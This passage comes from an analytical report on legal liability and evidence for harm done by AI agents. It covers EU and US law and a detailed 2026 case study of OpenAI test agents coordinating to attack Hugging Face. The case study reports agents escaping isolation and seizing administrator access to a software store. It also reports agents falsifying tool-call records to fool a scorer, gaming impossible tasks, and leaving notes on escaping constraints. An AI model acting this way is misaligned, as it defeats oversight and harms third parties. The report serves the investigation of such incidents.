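The first presumption would have put pressure on Tesla in the Benavides case, where the company failed for years to produce crash data stored on its own servers. It is less useful against a company that never recorded anything, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The AI Act's record-keeping duties will partly close this gap for high-risk systems. For other systems, claimants will probably rely on the fourth rule, which helps most when the evidence is poor. But the directive does not define "excessive difficulties" or "likely", so much will depend on how the first courts interpret them.

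### Who pays under the directive, and for what

The company that made the insulin app would be liable as its manufacturer. The developer of the underlying model would also be liable if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. If both are liable, the woman can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other.

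A company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on somebody else's product, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Contracts cannot exclude any of this liability towards the victim. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

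The three-year time limit also allows for difficulty in tracing the company responsible. It begins only when the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. If a victim needs two years to find out which company's agent hurt them, those years do not count towards the limit. However, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

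Manufacturers still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter for AI, since developers often cannot predict how a model will fail. But the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, and researchers have already documented many of the ways models fail. A manufacturer that still controls its software also cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

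The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Neither a European hospital that paid a forged invoice nor a bank customer whose agent made a bad trade would get anything under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause, and points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money. The directive therefore excludes much of the damage agents are likely to do, since many of them handle purchases and payments.

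### Which countries have transposed it

EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Until a country does so, a victim there generally cannot rely on it against a private company, although judges should interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The table combines a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), with later news from Germany and Austria.

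| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law published or prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some countries in the lower rows may have moved up since the survey, because the Netherlands and Slovakia were aiming to pass their laws in the autumn. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November but had sent no bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

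The national laws will differ in ways that affect proof. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make the fourth rule easier to use but may conflict with the directive. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from information it already holds. Finland would limit orders to how existing evidence is presented. The Danish approach would help AI claimants more, because a raw agent trace can run to thousands of entries that mean little to a judge.

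### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant proved that a defendant was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault led to the AI system's output. Companies as well as individuals could have claimed for any loss that national law compensates. A European hospital that proved a software firm was careless might therefore have used the presumption to recover its money.

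The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act works mainly through duties and fines and creates no general right to compensation, so it is a poor substitute for the proposal. A better argument against reviving it is that national fault rules and the new product rules may together be enough, but there are no judgments under the new product rules yet to test this.

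### Harm with several possible sources

Presumptions of defect and causation help victims who know whose product to complain about, but two older California cases deal with victims who did not.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in Charles Summers's direction at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. Each hunter was only 50 per cent likely to have caused the injury, so Summers would have lost against both under the usual standard of proof. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could.

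The rule in *Summers* depends on both hunters having been careless. Suppose the canary protocol, which traces an agent by marking the text it reads, matches two sessions to a scam, one belonging to the scammer and the other to an ordinary customer. *Summers* gives no reason to make the customer prove their innocence. The rule fits better if two companies released agents without spending limits and one of the agents emptied the victim's account, but nobody can tell which.

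*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that about 200 companies had sold to pregnant women. Judith Sindell alleged that the drug had given her a tumour, but she could not identify which company had made the pills her mother took. The court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

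The rule might apply to AI if a scammer cloned a man's voice to steal $100,000 from his mother, and any of four voice-cloning services could have produced the recording. A service with 50 per cent of the market would pay $50,000, and one with 5 per cent would pay $5,000. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, whereas voice services have different safeguards. A service that checks consent carefully would pay at the same rate as one that checks nothing. Market share is a reasonable measure of risk only for nearly identical products, and few AI systems are that similar.

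### Lawsuits, rules and the bills before Congress

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build". This policy works only if existing law makes someone liable. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, warned that under current law nobody may be liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

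Several bills would address this, though none is law. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Senator Mark Warner's bill deals with evidence. It would require consumer AI agents to record their actions and to work within an authorisation that the user can revoke.

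### Strict liability or negligence

The Hawley–Murphy and Trahan bills fall on opposite sides of an older dispute over negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If those accidents cost $10 million a year, the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer bears it, and so has a reason to raise prices, look for better precautions, or withdraw the product from uses where it does more harm than good.

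Strict liability also spares the victim from proving fault, which is the hardest part of the evidence. Courts have few settled standards for what a careful AI developer does, and the company usually holds the records of what it knew. Under this rule, developers gain nothing by avoiding tests to remain ignorant. But the victim must still show which system caused the harm, so strict liability does not help someone who cannot trace that system.

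The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful products. A developer that pays for all the harm its system causes but receives only part of the benefit may supply too few such systems. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) identifies systems that benefit outsiders as one of the few areas where AI presents a distinctive problem, and argues that tort law should be refined rather than replaced. One proposed refinement is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would matter in the United States because liability for manufacturing defects is still strict there.

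US courts will probably not impose strict liability on AI developers without legislation. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that they are unlikely to do so if they regard AI as socially useful. Ball prefers negligence with a safe harbour for companies that follow industry standards, or contracts in which AI systems negotiate how the parties share the risk. Contracts work for a hospital and its software supplier, which can bargain and insure. They protect a stranger injured by an AI agent much less well, because that person agreed to nothing and would depend on terms that two companies had written. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify where agents act with little supervision and can hurt outsiders than between businesses that chose to deal with each other.

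### Paying for harm and being guilty of it

A drawback of both strict liability and presumptions of proof is that courts decide who pays without finding out who was at fault, or sometimes even what happened. If the insulin app's maker loses because nobody can explain the model, the court will have established only that the company failed to prove the app wasn't defective. A small company may also lose because it cannot afford the experts it needs to rebut the presumption.

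Relying on these presumptions is usually acceptable for compensation. Somebody has to bear the cost of an unexplained injury, and the company is normally better able to insure against it than the patient. The company can then seek a contribution from the model's developer, and both of those parties have records and engineers. However, the presumptions weaken the incentive to find the cause. Once a victim has won, nobody in the case may have a reason to keep looking, and the same fault may injure somebody else.

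Criminal tribunals cannot work in this way, because they convict people only for their own guilt. The Rome Statute gives every accused person at the International Criminal Court the right not to face "any reversal of the burden of proof", so the court could not adopt a rule like the one in *Summers*. If two commanders each recklessly shelled a town and only one hit the hospital, the judges could not convict both of hitting it just because neither could prove that the shell was the other's. The appeal judges in Hadžihasanović's case reasoned similarly when they refused to find effective control by eliminating the alternatives.

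A civil judgment against an AI company may establish little about fault, even if the award is large, because the court may have presumed a defect when evidence was missing. Before citing a judgment as evidence that a developer was careless, an investigator should check whether the court relied on such a presumption or found fault based on the evidence.

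## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion worked through

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a closed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

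OpenAI trained the models, built the agents and set their tasks, so it was the developer, integrator, deployer and user. Unlike in the hospital case, an investigator therefore doesn't have to divide the blame among several companies. But it is still hard to establish what OpenAI's own staff controlled, knew and did, because there is much less public evidence about them than about the agents.

### What the agents reached

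Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. The two statements conflict unless OpenAI meant its own customers, so anyone citing either should specify whose customers' data it concerns.

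Hugging Face is the best source on its own losses, though any company that suffers a break-in has some reason to understate them. Its account is also not fully independent of OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack, so agreement between the two companies is weaker corroboration than if they had worked separately.

### Six days with the records

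Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 traces, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 traces of agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 traces. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They had previously thought it was a stage in some joint project. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would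 probably have missed one of the main coordinators.

The investigators also had a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into about 6,000 files. They also identified about 63,000 separate messages and think a few thousand more remain unidentified.

To check how complete the traces were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the traces for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The traces cover a little over 90 per cent of it, because most have small pieces missing. Since the sample was fairly small, about 3 per cent of the messages, or roughly 1,900, could still have come from agents outside the set even if all 100 had matched.

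The check also could not reveal agents that had never used the board, because it started from there, and some agents did pass files to each other elsewhere. Another limit is that both sets of records came from OpenAI, whereas the hospital could compare its trace with a list from its bank. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers on its own systems, so matching those against the traces would be a better test.

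The traces gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the steps in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not restore the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves, precisely enough to order events that happened hours apart but probably not to prove that an agent had read a particular message a few seconds before it acted.

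### Falsified entries in the traces

At least 96 of the traces, roughly 7 per cent, contain tool calls that the agents falsified. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators looked for subtler falsifications but found only small, obvious tests like this one. A good falsification would be hard to spot, so 7 per cent is a minimum.

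In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote false entries in their traces to fool an automated scorer that they predicted would read them, not to fool human investigators. The damage to the evidence is the same either way. Hashing the traces would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the software recorded them.

An agent's tool calls are normally better evidence than its written reasoning. In this intrusion, the agents falsified tool calls but made little effort to alter their reasoning, where they often discussed the falsification openly. The reasoning was therefore useful for deciding which tool calls to distrust.

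Some records no longer exist. In late June, agents had used an earlier message board inside an internal store from which they downloaded software. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, and the company says this erased all the messages. Nobody had sealed any of the remaining records in advance, so under HANSARD's evidence tiers they would support only hypotheses about the cause.

### How the two companies identified the attacker

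According to Willison, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

Hugging Face could see what the attackers did on its systems. But the attackers had used stolen credentials and staged the attack from a computing environment that belonged to another company's customer, so anyone tracing the traffic would have reached that customer first. OpenAI held step-by-step traces of the attack but, by its own account, did not know about it until Hugging Face raised the alarm. A protocol that plants recognisable text for AI companies to find in their logs might have connected the two companies' records sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

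OpenAI's admission established which organisation had run the agents, and the traces showed which models those agents ran on. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model", or HPIM. About 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off the model's filters against hacking for the test. The investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 10 per cent of the 1,196 traces in the larger set, but that set includes agents that used the board without joining the attack.

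OpenAI was testing HPIM internally and did not intend it for production, so the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* is wrong to state that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The attack is limited evidence about the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol because that version has its filters on.

The investigators found no human instruction to attack Hugging Face. The agents were told to use one specified flaw in one target program and warned that any other approach would fail. Once on the message board, they also received requests from one another and may have taken these as instructions.

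### Why the agents attacked

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot break into 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out the correct answers. But they believed a scorer would read their traces and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Hugging Face and several state attorneys general had described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's answers.

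The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The but-for test is of little use for individual agents in this case. One agent opened the main message board, but others had opened a smaller one about five hours earlier. A different agent found working Hugging Face credentials, but it was answering a request that other agents had also taken up. If either agent had been absent, the attack might still have happened, later or in another way.

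OpenAI's decisions are better candidates for but-for causes. The company connected all these agents to the same software store, let some of them run for days and switched off the hacking filters. Changing any one of these decisions might have prevented the attack, but only a replay could show how likely that was. The investigators could not query HPIM, and OpenAI told them the model was unavailable even to its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a poor substitute because it powered so few of the attackers. Even with HPIM, a faithful replay would need many agents running at once, since the attack grew out of their messages to one another.

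It is also unclear what the models had learned in training. The investigation did not cover this, and OpenAI removed some details of HPIM's training from the published report to protect its intellectual property. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. OpenAI also said in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using message boards during training since May. If agents that shared answers scored better, training may have taught them to look for such boards. If OpenAI kept copies of HPIM from before and after May, it could test this by comparing them, but outsiders cannot.

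### Using an implicated model to read the evidence

Many of the traces were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators tried to spot-check by hand.

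GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack it was helping to investigate. War crimes investigators are wary of accomplices' accounts for similar reasons. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model lied to them, though they noticed no instance of it. The model did make errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They worry that its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their coordination more impressive.

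These faults matter more for the findings about motive, which depend on which passages the model picked out and how it summarised them. They matter less where a search matched a message to the trace it came from, because anyone with the data can repeat the search. The investigators could have used another company's model to analyse a sample of the same traces, although OpenAI might not have agreed to show them to a competitor.

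### California's allegations about control

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group for unfair business practices and public nuisance. He is seeking court orders to change how OpenAI works, surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. These claims don't require proof of which agent did what.

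The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes from its experimental models the protections it builds into public ones. It also alleges that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable" environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it broke its internal policies. OpenAI's technical report describes the environment as secure and attributes the escape to a previously unknown flaw in the software store.

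The published evidence strongly supports the claim that OpenAI had control over the test. It had paused several evaluations in the week before the attack and could have kept them paused. Nobody disputes that it switched off the hacking filters. It had a good reason, since a test with the filters on would not measure what the model can do, but switching them off left OpenAI more dependent on its other barriers. The claim that the environment was secure is hard to accept, because agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages within a day of the restart. An unknown flaw may explain how the agents reached the internet, but it explains the messages less well, because agents had used the same store to communicate before.

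At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended the runs but do not know why. We would learn little from a scheduled shutdown, but if an employee stopped the agents after noticing what they were doing, OpenAI knew about the attack earlier than it has said. The record of who or what ended the runs is therefore among the first things an investigator should request.

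### What OpenAI knew before the restart

California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Ignoring such signs would resemble the conscious disregard for which Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds civilian superiors responsible, whereas missing them would be at most negligence. The complaint also relies on more general knowledge, such as OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade, but these alone prove little about this test.

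The dates that OpenAI has given are better evidence:

- **May:** agents use the software store to communicate with one another.
- **26 June:** agents gain administrator access to the store.
- **4 July:** heavy use by agents causes an outage.
- **5 July:** OpenAI begins a security investigation and then pauses a number of evaluations.
- **6 July:** OpenAI replaces the store.
- **7 July:** OpenAI approves the restart of experiments.
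- **8 July:** agents begin to communicate through the new store.

By the time of the restart, OpenAI had been working to fix the flaw that gave the agents administrator access. It therefore had specific notice that its agents could take over this software, though not that they would attack another company. The agents later escaped through a separate flaw, which helps OpenAI's case somewhat. But the recent failure in the same software gave OpenAI good reason to watch the restarted agents closely.

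This would look less serious if OpenAI discovered the messages from May only when it investigated the attack, because they would then not be evidence of earlier notice. It would also look less serious if the people who approved the restart did not know what the security team had found. The approval and the team's reports would show what each group knew.

OpenAI also told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents could be strong evidence of notice if many of them happened before July and OpenAI recognised them at the time. If OpenAI found most of them later by searching old logs, they would instead be evidence of poor monitoring.

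### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI investigated the outage within a day, paused some evaluations and replaced the store. But it restarted the experiments three days after the outage, and then failed to notice a large attack by its own agents until the victim told it. That failure is the best public evidence that its monitoring was inadequate.

OpenAI has since said it is building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. These measures suggest it could have done more before the attack, but they do not prove that it was careless to wait.

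OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied to the lawsuit that California was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Testimony to Congress gives this some support. METR and similar organisations have said that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But a common practice can still be careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none.

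California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the roughly 80 incidents. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports.

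Others gave mixed accounts of OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues found its researchers forthcoming. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 21 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Four days later he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. None of this refutes California's allegation, because a company can be open with invited researchers but guarded with a prosecutor. The subpoenas and OpenAI's replies would be much better evidence.

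### Demands to preserve and produce records

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand that the company preserve its records. The letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 11 categories of material, including records about OpenAI's discovery of the attack, the unreleased model, earlier intrusions by its agents, and any complaints or recommendations about safeguards. The attorneys general warn that a court could punish OpenAI for failing to keep these records. They also demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks.

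The categories are well chosen, because they cover what OpenAI knew and how it responded as well as the attack itself. However, the letter arrived four weeks after OpenAI had erased the earlier message board. A court would be unlikely to punish OpenAI for the erasure, because the attack had not yet happened and OpenAI had no obvious reason to expect a lawsuit. The letter includes a request for "all materials" about the unreleased model but does not mention its weights. It would have been better to name them, because nobody can replay the incident without them.

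The letter also lists warning signs before the attack. An agent had reportedly left notes telling later versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's constraints, earlier tests had disconnected monitoring systems, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests at once. The attorneys general took these claims from press reports, at least one of which relied on unnamed sources. The claims are useful leads to particular documents and witnesses, but the letter is not proof that they are true.

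A preservation demand asks a company to keep its records, while a subpoena orders it to hand them over. Alabama, which had signed the letter, announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than seven weeks later.

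### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI set the dates that the METR and Redwood investigation would cover and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions, on whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

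The investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after hearing OpenAI's comments.

Critics say this arrangement is worse than an air accident inquiry, where the company under investigation does not choose the questions. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records. Manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, but the board writes its own conclusions. When the board investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, it would have missed most of Uber's part in the death if it had looked only at how the car behaved that night.

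METR defends the arrangement. It took free credits from OpenAI but no payment, and Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They add that OpenAI gave them more data whenever they found gaps, and they consider early access for outsiders a good precedent. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

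The critics are right that OpenAI had too much influence over the questions. There is less reason to doubt the answers, because the finding that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organised an attack over several days makes OpenAI look bad. The report is good evidence of what the agents did. It is not evidence that OpenAI did enough to prevent the attack, because it did not cover that question. A public body with the power to demand records could have investigated it, though probably not in the four weeks this report took, given that the Tempe investigation lasted about 20 months.

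OpenAI's own report is even less independent. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a review with outside advisers under its Safety and Security Committee. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

### The findings and how strong they are

| Finding or allegation | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers accessed five Hugging Face customer datasets | Hugging Face's own investigation | Fairly strong; the total damage is less certain |
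| OpenAI's agents carried out the attack | OpenAI's admission, its traces and Hugging Face's investigation | Very strong |
| About 700 agents took part and coordinated through a message board | About 1,300 traces and over 70,000 messages and files | Strong, though the number is approximate |
| About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on HPIM and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol | The traces | Fairly strong; other models may have played a small part |
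| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Their reasoning and messages, which GPT-5.6 Sol largely analysed | Moderate |
| Impossible tasks and a shared software store helped cause the attack | The sequence of events and the agents' reasoning; no replay | Moderate |
| Training taught the agents to accept orders from one another | One researcher's suggestion | Weak |
| OpenAI could have stopped or restricted the test | Its pause and replacement of the store in early July | Strong |
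| OpenAI knew before the restart that agents had taken over its software store | OpenAI's account of its security investigation | Strong for the company; unclear for the people who approved the restart |
| OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate | Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI did not | Strong |
| Allegation: OpenAI ignored signs that agents were misusing outsiders' systems | California's complaint; press reports cited by 15 states | Unproven |
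| Allegation: OpenAI obstructed California's investigation | California's description of the subpoena responses, which OpenAI disputes | Unproven |
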